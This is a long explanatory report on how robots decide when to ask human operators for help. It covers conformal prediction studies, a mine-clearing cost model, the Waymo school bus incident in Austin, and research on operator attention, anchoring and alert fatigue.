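AmbiK is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs of written kitchen instructions. In each pair, one instruction is clear and the other is nearly identical but ambiguous, such as an order to pour coffee into "a mug" when there is a glass mug and a ceramic one. KnowNo and two related methods mostly asked every time or not at all. A good method would produce a larger set of options for the ambiguous instruction in each pair. Ivanova and colleagues' text and table are inconsistent about how often this happened, but the best value in the table is only 0.44. A much simpler method, in which the language model labels its own choice "certain"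 or "uncertain", captured the user's intention more often in most of the tests. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all far behind current ones, so the scores may be a poor guide to how a newer model would do. The paired design is still useful because a robot that always asks cannot do well on it.

Xu and colleagues applied conformal prediction to recognizing which of a building's rooms fits a description, a task closer to identifying an object. Their tests covered 1,504 rooms. Without help, the robot picked the right room about 12% of the time. When a model wrote out its own set of possible rooms, the robot asked for help in 15% of cases and succeeded in 19%. Conformal prediction raised that success rate to 31% with the same amount of help. Better-chosen questions clearly helped, but the robot was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time. Conformal prediction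 cannot make a weak classifier accurate, and with this one the robot would need to ask many more questions to be reliable.

In this study, having a model declare itself certain or uncertain led to a question every time, but the same simple method was among the better ones in *AmbiK*. Its behaviour evidently depends on the model and the task, so a designer can't rely on it without testing.

### Doubt that a question cannot resolve

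KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever action it chooses. Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering, the method in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), drops that assumption and distinguishes an ambiguous instruction from a task that the robot's controller cannot perform.

The controller first proposes ten sequences of movements. A second model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes those results in words. Another vision-language model then scores the descriptions against the user's instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction removes the options with low scores, and the robot does one of three things:

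- If a single movement sequence remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls, and later trains on the correction.

In one experiment, a robot arm had to put a cup into one of two bins. Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with a target of 85%, and tested it on 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. On the ambiguous instructions, an earlier system without calibration succeeded ten times and chose a wrong movement eight times. The calibrated system succeeded 13 times, chose wrongly twice, and rightly asked for help in the other five trials. On clear instructions it succeeded 17 times, against 16 for the earlier system. A safety rule should reduce wrong movements in this way, though 20 ambiguous trials is a small sample.

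The number of questions depended on how the system obtained its scores. When Yuan and colleagues had the model reason step by step before scoring, it classified nearly everything as ambiguous, and the robot asked almost every time. The system did better when the model first listed what the user might have meant and then scored the movements under each possibility.

Zhang and colleagues measured the value of well-chosen questions more directly, by limiting how many the robot could ask. They simulated the answers and compared several ways to choose which objects in an image to ask about. One of their own methods tested each object separately and asked only if conformal prediction left both "target" and "not the target" as possible labels. The other ranked all the objects in the image and asked about the top five in order. Ranking did very well with few questions, but it could not find a target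 outside the top five. Testing objects separately took slightly more questions but reached higher final accuracy. At every question limit, both methods beat the alternatives, which included random questions and a version of KnowNo. That version used the model's stated confidence instead of the internal scores Ren and colleagues used, so the comparison does not test the original KnowNo.

They then tested their estimator on a real Fetch robot, which has one arm and a camera in its head. The robot had to sort household objects after instructions such as "pick all medical objects", in 70 trials for each method. Three versions with the estimator each chose the wrong object between two and nine times. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones now outperform, made 26 such errors when it controlled the robot alone and 28 when it used the researchers' object detector. Better perception did not reduce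 its errors, which suggests that GPT-5.1 failed mainly because it acted when it should have asked. The researchers assumed that the person answering was always reliable, as does the cost calculation above.

*PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the threshold with experience. The user chooses a sensitivity, which is the share of cases needing help in which the robot asks for it. The researchers set it to 0.9. The program estimates the current sensitivity over a window of 50 steps and adjusts the threshold to correct any shortfall. As printed, the formula makes the robot ask less when it has asked too little, so it probably contains a sign error. In simulation, a robot that requested demonstrations this way placed blocks of unfamiliar colours correctly 78.3% of the time. A robot trained on the same number of ready-made demonstrations did so 16.7% of the time, but none of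 its demonstrations included the new colours.

The adjustment depends on a teacher who corrects every wrong movement, because the program has to count the times the robot should have asked and didn't. Nobody in a mine lane can provide that count during the mission. A team could collect it on a training range with dummy mines, then set the limits before the landing.

### Objects that are not on the list

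These methods can all fail at once on an unfamiliar object. A classifier with a fixed list of classes might assign a mine of a new design a 0.99 probability of being a "non-mine bottom object". The cost rule would then treat the mine as safe, and conformal prediction would return only the wrong label, with no sign of doubt. Calibration on familiar objects does not reveal the problem.

The "none of the above" option in Yuan and colleagues' system suggests a possible remedy, but it applies to actions rather than object identities, and it depends on a model that can interpret the phrase. An ordinary image classifier would have to learn such a label from examples, and no team has examples of every unfamiliar object.

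The robot can instead check how closely an object resembles the labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues' estimator uses this resemblance to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If there are many similar examples and the model was often wrong about them, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the object is of a kind known to cause errors. If there are few similar examples, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the estimator lacks evidence. Epistemic uncertainty rose steadily when the researchers added noise to the images, covered parts of them or garbled the wording. It was also higher when the labelled examples came from a different kind of image. These tests are encouraging, but they used degraded or mismatched images, and the program might still rate a new type of mine as similar to the labelled examples.

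For the mine lane, this means the robot also asks the operator to identify an object when too few labelled examples resemble it, whatever score the classifier gives. At a new site, this could at first apply to almost everything on the seabed, so the team would benefit from collecting and labelling some local images before the mission.

### Another look before asking

A robot should take a second look before asking the operator, from a different angle or with a camera after the sonar, only if doing so makes the question unnecessary often enough to justify the extra look.

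In an invented example, the robot can take a close-up photo in one minute, at a waiting cost of 0.5. A program that examines the photo recognizes 95% of mines and mistakes 5% of harmless objects for mines. If the initial chance that the object is a mine is 0.3, the program reports a mine 32% of the time. The chance then rises to 0.89, above the upper limit, and the robot marks the object without asking, at an expected cost of about 1.1. In the other 68% of cases, the chance falls to 0.022, still eleven times the lower limit, so the robot has to ask.

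The expected total for looking first is 0.5 + 0.32 × 1.1 + 0.68 × 2, or about 2.2, compared with 2 for asking straight away, so this look is not worth a minute. It would be worthwhile if it took less than about 35 seconds, or if the robot had to wait for the operator anyway. It would also be worthwhile if the operator were busier. With a question at 5, the expected total is about 4.25 for looking first and 5 for asking straight away.

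The camera helps mainly when it confirms a mine. To lower the chance that the object is a mine from 0.3 to below 0.002, a picture would have to favour "harmless" by more than 200 to 1, and few pictures taken in murky water are that clear.

Looking repeatedly can make the robot too confident that an object is harmless. Suppose it takes two close-ups from the same position and the program reports "harmless" both times. If the robot treats the reports as independent, the chance that the object is a mine falls from 0.3 to 0.022 and then to 0.0012, which is below the lower limit, so the robot drives past without asking. But if whatever hid a mine in the first picture also hid it in the second, the second report adds no information. The chance is then still 0.022, and driving past has an expected loss of 22.

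Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with the Fetch robot, whose camera kept photographing the same table. They found that multiplying the evidence from similar views made the robot overconfident, so they took a weighted average of the old and new estimates instead. A repeated picture then leaves the estimated probability unchanged. A view from the far side of the object, or from a different sensor, should get more weight because it is less likely to repeat the same mistake.

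The Fetch robot could also clear away objects that blocked its view. Its planner deducted 2 points for asking a question and 5 for grasping the wrong object, and added points for removing something that might hide a target. The planner did not let the robot ask about an object that was still blocked, because the robot could not see it properly and the person's answer would have been unreliable. A mine-clearing robot cannot push things aside on the seabed, but it can move to get a clear view of the object before taking the picture for the operator.

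## Asking the question and checking the answer

The limits for the mine lane assume that the operator always answers correctly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless car asked a person about the vehicle ahead, got a wrong answer and acted on it.

### The school bus in Austin

The car belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to that account, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 in the morning to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for those signals. The Waymo, with nobody inside, was coming the other way and stopped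 first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo sent the company's remote staff a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, without a crash.

The car had stopped, asked about the right thing and received a wrong answer. NTSB has not said what caused the error. Its account does not cover what the agent could see, how long they looked or how many other requests they were handling, so it does not establish workload as the cause. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, but that ratio does not show how busy this agent was that morning. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human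 Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence in its headline, since the article itself says that NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on remote staff at seven self-driving companies, raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driver's licence or that a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. The Waymo agents the report criticizes for lacking US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus had already been standing there long enough for several cars to pass it. The connection could still have been unusually bad.

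A software defect had caused Waymo cars to pass school buses before. Cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo finished installing corrected software on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

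The regulator now doubts that the correction was enough. On 9 November 2026 it opened a review of 2,895 vehicles, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The review has yet to look for the causes of the later incidents, so it does not explain the Austin agent's answer. NTSB's investigation began in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says it could take up to 24 months and warns against guessing the root cause before then.

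### What to put in a request

The prompt combined two questions, which made the agent's answer hard to interpret. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any lights. Separate prompts about the bus and the signals would have made clear which of these the agent meant.

A yes/no question is quick to answer and works well when the robot has a single guess to check. Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, built a robot that hands people objects from a table. When it is unsure which object someone wants, it points at one and asks "this one?" Pointing makes it fairly clear which object the question is about. A remote operator with four robots in a mine lane needs a substitute for pointing, such as an outline round the object in the picture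 and a marker on a map.

An open question ("What is this?") lets the operator name something the robot's program has no label for, such as a lobster pot. But the operator has to type or speak the answer, and a program has to interpret it. Whitney and colleagues' robot looks for words on two short lists. It counts "sure" as a yes and "not" as a no, so "not sure" counts as one of each. Under their formula the two cancel out and the robot's estimate doesn't change. This is the right result, but only by chance, so a designer shouldn't rely on this method in a minefield.

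A short list of answers avoids the interpretation problem and still allows more than yes or no. The robot could fill the list with the labels in its conformal prediction set. The list also needs a "something else" option, because if the set omits the true label, the operator would otherwise have only wrong answers to choose from.

The list of answers also needs "cannot tell". Suppose that one picture in ten shows nothing useful, and that an operator who must choose calls half of those objects harmless. In the invented case, where the chance of a mine is 0.3 and the penalty for passing one is 1,000, these guesses lead to an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 15 per request. If the operator can choose "cannot tell" and the robot then marks the object as a mine, the average penalty from those pictures is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 per request.

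**The type of picture should suit what the operator has to identify.** A still is usually enough for an object lying on the seabed, and two stills from different sides are better. Stills are poor for flashing lights, because the camera may catch the light between flashes. Nobody has reported whether that happened in Austin, but School Bus Fleet mentions that Waymo and the school district planned tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns. Video takes more of the operator's time and needs a better connection. A map helps the operator tell one robot's object from another's, but doesn't show what the object is.

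The request should also give the consequence of each answer. The Austin prompt, as NTSB quotes it, did not mention that "No" would send the car past the bus. An agent who knows that may look for another second. For the mine lane, the answer buttons could carry the consequences:

| Answer | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| Mine | Marks the object and goes round it |
| Harmless object | Drives past it |
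| Something else | Keeps its distance and opens a line for a description |
| Cannot tell | Takes a picture from another side, or marks the object if it already has |

### Whether to show the robot's guess

In *How Robots' Questions Affect the Accuracy of the Human Responses*, Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) varied how much context a robot gave when asking a question, whether it stated its uncertainty, whether it offered its own prediction, and whether it asked people to describe what they had based their answer on. These choices affected how accurately people answered, so a team should test its wording on operators before settling on it.

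Whether to show the operator the robot's own prediction is the hardest of these decisions. The prediction can direct a hurried operator to the right feature of a picture, but it can also cause *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in 27 radiologists, who sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each time, they were shown a category that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of these suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right about 82% of the time with a correct suggestion and less than half the time with a wrong one.

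Reading a mammogram is like reading a sonar image, since in both a trained person looks for a faint shape in a poor picture. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and did not test operators without suggestions, so it does not show that they would do better without any. It does show that a wrong guess from the robot could remove most of the value of asking. This risk is greater because the robot asks about the objects on which its guesses are least reliable.

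Several self-driving companies nevertheless routinely show staff the machine's guess. They described their methods in letters to Senator Markey, which his office published together. The first letter, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), describes staff who give a truck information or advice in unusual situations such as a road closure. According to Motional's letter, the company's car stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents also approve choices that the vehicle proposes, and Zoox's staff can see what the vehicle intends to do. Approving a plan takes less time than devising one, but the agent sees the machine's answer before forming their own.

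A mine-clearing team could have the operator answer before seeing the robot's scores, then let the operator reconsider if the scores disagree with the answer. This takes slightly longer, but it keeps the scores from influencing the first answer, which matters when the robot combines that answer with its own evidence.

### What human error does to the cost of asking

Suppose the operator in the invented case calls 2% of mines harmless, and the robot drives past any object given that label. The expected cost of asking rises from 2 to 2 + 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 8. Marking the object as a mine without asking costs 7, so asking is no longer worthwhile. If the operator calls only 1% of mines harmless, asking costs 5 and is worthwhile again. The two choices have the same expected cost when the operator calls one mine in 60 harmless.

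These sums ignore false alarms, in which the operator calls a harmless object a mine. False alarms matter much less, since an operator who mistook 5% of harmless objects for mines would add only 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.35.

By the same calculation, the operator's errors change the range of probabilities in which the robot should ask. If the operator misses a fraction *e* of mines and the object is a mine with probability *p*, asking costs 2 + 1,000*pe* and marking costs 10(1 − *p*). Asking therefore costs less than marking when *p* is below 8 ÷ (10 + 1,000*e*).

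| Share of mines the operator calls harmless | Cost of asking at 0.3 | Upper limit for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 8 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 17 | 0.13 |

The lower limit stays close to 0.002, so an unreliable operator is still useful for objects that are probably harmless, because few of the wrong answers will be about real mines. When an object is fairly likely to be a mine, the robot does better to mark it without asking the operator.

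To use this table, a team needs the operator's real error rate, which is hard to measure. By the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample, showing that operators miss fewer than one mine in 60 takes 180 pictures of mines without a miss. The pictures also have to resemble those that robots send, because an operator who misses 1% of mines in clear training images may miss far more of the mines that a classifier could not identify.

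The companies that wrote to Markey check their agents. Waymo says that it measures correctness and handling time, withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and retrains everyone every six months. Tesla audits a random selection of help requests and takes agents off duty for coaching if it finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training. None of the seven letters gives the share of answers that are wrong. Measuring handling time may encourage agents to answer quickly when they should look longer.

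Wrong answers are easier to find on a road than on the seabed. Koopman points out that most reports about Waymo and school buses come from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras.

### Combining the answer with the robot's evidence

So far the robot has followed the operator's answer, whatever its own sensors indicated. Bayes' rule lets it combine the answer with its sensor readings. The robot multiplies the odds that the object is a mine by how often operators give this answer when the object is a mine, then divides by how often they give it when the object is harmless.

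If the chance of a mine is 0.3, the odds are 3 to 7. An operator who misses 2% of mines and raises no false alarms says "harmless" for 2% of mines and for every harmless object, so that answer multiplies the odds by 0.02. The odds fall to 0.06 to 7, a chance of about 0.0085, which is still about four times the lower limit of 0.002.

Whitney and colleagues' robot uses the same rule. It assumes that a person will answer "this one?" truthfully 99% of the time. If two markers on the table are equally likely and the person says "no" to the first, the chance they want the other rises from 50% to 99%, and the robot can hand it over without a second question. The robot uses points to choose between asking and acting: 10 for the right object, minus 12.5 for the wrong one, minus 6 for a question and minus 1 for waiting. In a study with 16 people, it was 2.17 seconds faster and 2.1% more accurate than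 a leading alternative. It was the most accurate method when the objects were easy to confuse and the fastest when they were not.

The 99% figure is an assumption about cooperation, which is reasonable when people are answering questions about their own wishes. When the operator is identifying mines, the team has to replace it with measured rates of missed mines and false alarms, and may need separate rates for clear and murky pictures.

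Multiplying the odds this way treats the operator's answer as independent evidence, but often it is only partly independent. Silt that hides a mine's shape can mislead both the classifier and the operator. If the operator saw the robot's guess first, they may agree only because they saw it. In both cases the robot becomes overconfident, as it did when it treated two pictures from the same position as independent.

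### When to ask a second person

After the first operator says "harmless", the robot has the same choices as before, but the chance that the object is a mine is now 0.0085. Driving past has an expected loss of 8.5, and marking the object has an expected loss of about 9.9. Asking another operator is clearly the best choice, with an expected loss of about 2.2, counting 2 for asking and about 0.2 for the risk that this person also misses a mine.

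If the robot asks a second person only when the first answers "harmless", the expected total cost is about 3.5. The first question adds 2, the second adds about 1.4 because the robot needs it about 71% of the time, and the risk that both operators miss the mine adds 0.12. The total is half the cost of marking the object at once, although asking one such operator and acting on the answer was worse than marking. If the second answer takes four minutes, the total rises to about 4.9.

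The saving depends on the second person making different mistakes. If they repeat the first operator's misses 60% of the time, the total comes to about 7 and the saving disappears. A supervisor who looks briefly at the same screen and agrees adds very little. The second operator should therefore not see the first answer, and should get a picture from another side if the robot can take one.

A single "harmless" is enough for any object whose chance of being a mine starts below about 0.09, because with the same 2% miss rate the answer brings that chance below 0.002. An answer of "mine" doesn't need checking either, because the penalty for marking a harmless object is only 10. Until now, the mine-lane rule has cleared an object whenever an operator answered "harmless". The rule can include all this by also requiring the chance of a mine after the answer to be below the lower limit. If it isn't,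 the robot must ask a different person.

Waymo's cars alert staff to a suspected collision, but according to the company's letter, they are designed to pull over as a precaution on their own evidence, whether or not staff confirm the collision. In Austin, however, one agent's word was enough to end a cautious action that the car had already taken.

### Whether vehicles can reject bad advice

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their vehicles can refuse unsafe advice. Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, and Nuro's can override it. Motional's car will not proceed if it detects an object in its path. Zoox promised that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its system decides whether to use what an agent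 provides.

Markey's report attributes this claim to every company, but Tesla's letter makes a narrower one. It describes a "safety envelope" for remote actions, with conditions such as low speed, a good connection and a stationary start for direct control. Those conditions would not catch an operator's wrong answer about a bus.

According to the report, the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. Waymo's letter is dated five weeks after the incident. Markey had asked Waymo to describe any crash, disengagement or near-miss in which remote staff had played a part, and Waymo declined, citing business confidentiality. The NTSB published its account two weeks later. The case shows that the car's ability to reject advice did not prevent this violation, though one case can't show how often Waymo's cars accept bad advice.

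In Waymo's example of a refusal, an agent suggested a path, and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors. But the car that asked whether it was facing a school bus with active signals had not settled the matter itself, so it had no certain fact to check the answer against. Looking for obstacles wouldn't have helped if the lane beside the bus was clear. Waymo's cars broke the law by driving past stopped buses even though, according to its own recall notice, their sensors for avoiding people and collisions kept working.

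A car can weigh an agent's answer about what an object is against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car estimated a 90% chance that the object was an active school bus, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. If the agent answers "No", the chance that it is an active school bus is still one in 12. If the car's initial estimate had been 99%, the chance would be one in two. Waymo does not explain in its letter whether its software makes such a comparison, and NTSB has not published the car's confidence.

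Letting the car overrule people freely has a drawback. If an agent's "No" has a one in 12 chance of being wrong, a car that ignored every such answer would be mistaken 11 times out of 12 and would repeatedly block traffic beside parked buses. Asking a second agent would settle most of these cases. If the second agent also says "No", and the two agents' errors are independent, the chance that "No" is wrong falls to about one in 1,100. The car has already stopped, so it can stay where it is until the second agent answers.

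## Why busy operators miss requests

An operator can correct a robot only by answering its request, and a busy operator may not answer. Apart from queues, which are a staffing problem, a missed request has four likely causes: the operator didn't notice it, put it off, forgot it after an interruption, or ignored it because recent requests had been about unimportant objects such as rocks. Louder alerts could make operators ignore even more requests.

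*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) measured how often people handle a robot's requests in time. Ten pairs of people worked with a robot that fetched medicines from shelves. One person in each pair stood near the robot and wore a headset that displayed its requests, while the other helped remotely from a screen. Both solved small Sudoku puzzles as their primary task. The researchers staged problems such as a hidden marker or a failed grasp, and the robot sent each problem to one of the two.

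When the robot chose the person at random, the pairs solved 69% of the problems within a time limit, which was shorter for urgent problems. The people near the robot solved 99% in time, while the remote operators solved only 40.5%. A program that chose the person by ability, past speed and share of the work raised the overall rate to 85% and the remote operators' rate to 55%.

Even with the better method, the remote operators were late with 45% of the problems they received. The time limit covered the whole period from the robot's message to the solution, so the figure includes both late starts and slow work. Slow work probably explains much of it. For a simulation, the researchers assumed, based on an earlier study, that a remote operator takes 40 to 90 seconds and a local one takes 10 to 50.

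These requests were for help with a stuck robot, not for the identity of an object, and a Sudoku puzzle is easier to put off than a call from headquarters. But the experiment directly measured late responses to robots. The evidence on the separate causes comes mostly from alarms, search targets and spoken questions, which only partly resemble a robot's question.

### Alerts that nobody hears

François Vachon, Sébastien Tremblay and four researchers from Toulouse tested 28 experienced pilots in a flight simulator, according to ULaval Nouvelles' *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). Each pilot made two landings, and each time an alarm signalled a landing gear problem. Every pilot noticed it in calm weather. In the other landing, the pilots also had to cope with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. According to *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, 11 of the 28 then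 failed to report the alarm or react to it properly.

They attribute this to *inattentional deafness*, the failure to notice an audible sound because one's attention is on something else. Practice seems to help, since only three of the 11 had already heard the alarm in the calm landing. The other eight had flown the windshear landing first. A mine-clearing team could let operators hear the request sound during a busy exercise before the mission.

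The pilots were experienced and the alarm concerned their own aircraft, so inexperience or indifference probably doesn't explain why they missed it. But a mine-lane operator knows that the robots will ask questions, and people probably notice a sound more often when they expect it. Landing in windshear is also harder than most of what an operator does at a desk. The 39% figure therefore shows that trained people can miss an alarm, but it doesn't predict how many requests an operator will miss.

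It is also unclear which kinds of work keep people from noticing alerts. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed a brief tone during an easy visual task, but only seven did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues then looked for the same effect in four experiments with listening tasks and did not find it. A designer therefore can't assume that an operator studying a crowded chart will notice a sound, and should test separately whether an operator listening to the radio will.

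The number of different alert sounds may also affect whether operators notice a request. *Busy and confused?* builds on earlier evidence that both a high mental load and a large variety of alerts can impair people's attention to sounds. In its simulated aviation task, 60 participants listened for one, two or three different tones under varying mental load. Giving each of the four robots its own sound might help an operator tell them apart, but it could also make all the sounds harder to notice. A single request sound, with the robot's name on the screen, is the simpler choice until a team has tested separate sounds.

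### Requests that the operator puts off or forgets

An operator may hear a request and decide to finish something else first. Joyner (2006), in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload*, shows how much an operator's tasks compete. Twenty students acted as tank gunners in a simulator while also looking after a ground robot. A synthetic voice, which stood in for the rest of the crew, asked them a question roughly every 33 seconds. Some questions tested their memory of call signs, and others were about directions, such as where the enemy was relative to the robot.

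| Second job | Gunnery targets found, out of 20 | Spoken questions answered correctly | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 92.5% | 22.4 |
| Watching the robot's video | 12.2 | 92.1% | 29.1 |
| Managing a robot that drove itself | 10.0 | 85.5% | 35.5 |
| Driving the robot | 9.3 | 85.9% | 43.0 |

The students rated how demanding the work was, with higher numbers meaning more demanding. The spoken questions are the closest thing here to a confirmation request, because a machine asked them and a busy person had to reply. The share of correct answers fell by about seven percentage points when the students had to manage or drive a robot. The score counts wrong and missing answers together, and the questions had no pictures.

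The harm to the primary task was larger. Students who also drove the robot found almost a third fewer gunnery targets than those with no second task. For a real gunner, one question could do almost no harm most of the time but severe harm during an attack.

Putting off a request is therefore often the right decision. Joyner's experiment followed up on a computer model of a tank crew, in which the gunner sometimes stopped looking for targets to tend a robot, a mistake that could get the crew killed. A more insistent alert would push operators towards the same mistake. They need a way to judge how long the robot can wait, so the request should show the time left and what the robot will do when that time runs out.

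An operator can also put off a request more safely if the evidence stays available. When the robot drove itself, the students found 34.5% of the targets along its route but 61% of those at its stops, where it took still pictures for them to examine. A still picture remains on the screen until the operator is free, whereas a target in a moving view passes out of sight. The robot's software also pointed out possible targets at the stops, which may explain part of the difference.

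Operators who postpone a request have to remember it later. None of these experiments counted how many postponed requests people forgot, so the remedies rest on practical experience. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes a NASA-led team's entry in a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The rules allowed only one person to supervise all the robots as they explored tunnels and caves. With four robots, setup and deployment alone involved about 60 tasks, which a program called Copilot tracked and scheduled.

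The first version of Copilot reduced what the supervisor had to remember but added work, because they had to start many tasks by hand and then confirm that the tasks were complete. It showed the next four tasks at the top of a scrolling list, which worked badly with more robots, especially when the supervisor postponed tasks and did them out of order. The team then automated more of the tasks and placed each robot's tasks next to its status on the screen.

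For the mine lane, this suggests keeping each open request, with its picture, next to the robot that sent it until someone answers. A reminder can follow when a request is about to time out. If all four robots have open requests and each sends a reminder every minute, the operator gets four alerts a minute, so it would be better to combine them into one. Reminders also have to stop once someone answers, or operators learn that an alert may be about something they have already dealt with.

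### When earlier requests proved needless

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested what happens when an alert is often wrong. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for camouflaged objects on the ground, and watched gauges for system failures. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert when it detected a failure. One aid was always right. The other two were 60% reliable; one made mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses.

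A failure counted as missed if the pilot did not report it within 30 seconds, much as a request counts as missed when it times out. The table gives the results for failures that occurred while the pilots were busy examining a target.

| Aid | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
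| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Pilots with either of the two unreliable aids did worse than pilots with no aid. Eye tracking showed why this happened with the aid that gave false alarms. Pilots using it took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with about 4 seconds in the other two groups with an aid, and then spent longer checking whether the alert was real. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, so a team that tests its alerts on an idle operator could miss the problem.

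Each group had only about ten pilots, and the researchers told them beforehand which kind of error to expect. That warning may have caused some of the distrust, since the aid gave only three false alarms in the whole experiment. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that false alarms might affect people differently from misses because they are more noticeable or because they change how much people trust the system.

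When a robot asks about a rock, the operator has to turn away from other work to look at it, even though the question isn't strictly a false alarm, because the robot never claimed the rock was a mine. This happens constantly under the mine-lane rule. Asking saves the most when the chance of a mine is about 1%, and at that chance about 99 of every 100 questions concern harmless objects. By contrast, at least two-thirds of the alerts from the worst aid in the drone experiment were genuine.

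**A rule can therefore be right about each question and still produce so many questions that operators learn to ignore them.** The calculations in the invented case don't capture this, because they count the harm of a question as 2 however many came before it. Suppose that each needless question makes the operator slower to respond to later ones, and that a team estimates this extra harm at 1. The total harm of a question is then 3, and the lower limit for asking rises from 0.002 to 0.003. Since nobody may raise that limit at run time, the team has to estimate the extra harm before the mission.

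The system can cut needless questions without accepting more risk. If two robots find the same object, it can send a single request. The robot can also take a second look while the operator is busy, which can settle some cases. The system could also label requests as routine or urgent, so that requests about a hundred rocks do not delay the response to a likely mine. But the label shows the operator the robot's estimate before they have looked at the picture, which risks the same anchoring that affected the radiologists.

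Asking fewer questions also carries a risk. Wickens and colleagues distinguish *compliance*, the readiness to respond when an alert sounds, from *reliance*, the readiness to assume all is well when it is silent. Pilots with the perfect aid spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the gauges, less than half as much as pilots with no aid. This freed their attention for other work, and it was safe because the aid missed nothing. A robot that seldom asks could teach its operator the same habit, so that the operator isn't watching when the robot confidently labels a mine harmless.

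Psychologists call excessive reliance of this kind *complacency*. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The mine-lane operator works under these conditions. Asking operators to watch the robots more closely would take attention from the primary task. The pilots whose aid missed failures looked at the gauges more, 18.6% of the time, and found only 61% of the objects on the ground, compared with 89% for pilots with no aid. The researchers treat that difference as a trend rather than a firm result.

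### When real mines are rare

Even operators who answer every request can miss a dangerous object after a long run of harmless ones. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for targets. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers, who are trained for such searches.

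These results apply more closely to a robot's picture than the alarm experiments do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that older research on rare signals had people watch for something brief, whereas a screener examines an image that stays until they move on. The mine-lane operator's picture also stays, but a screener has to find the target in the image, while the robot outlines the object and asks the operator what it is.

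Suppose, as an extreme case, that the operator has seen so many rocks that they call 30% of mines harmless. For an object with a 30% chance of being a mine, the expected loss from asking rises from 2 to 92, while the expected loss from marking the object stays at 7. Asking is then better than marking only when the chance of a mine is below about 2.6%. At 1%, the expected loss is 5 for asking and 9.9 for marking, so the robot should still ask. But after one "harmless" answer the chance of a mine is still about 0.3%, which is above the lower limit, so the robot has to ask a second person.

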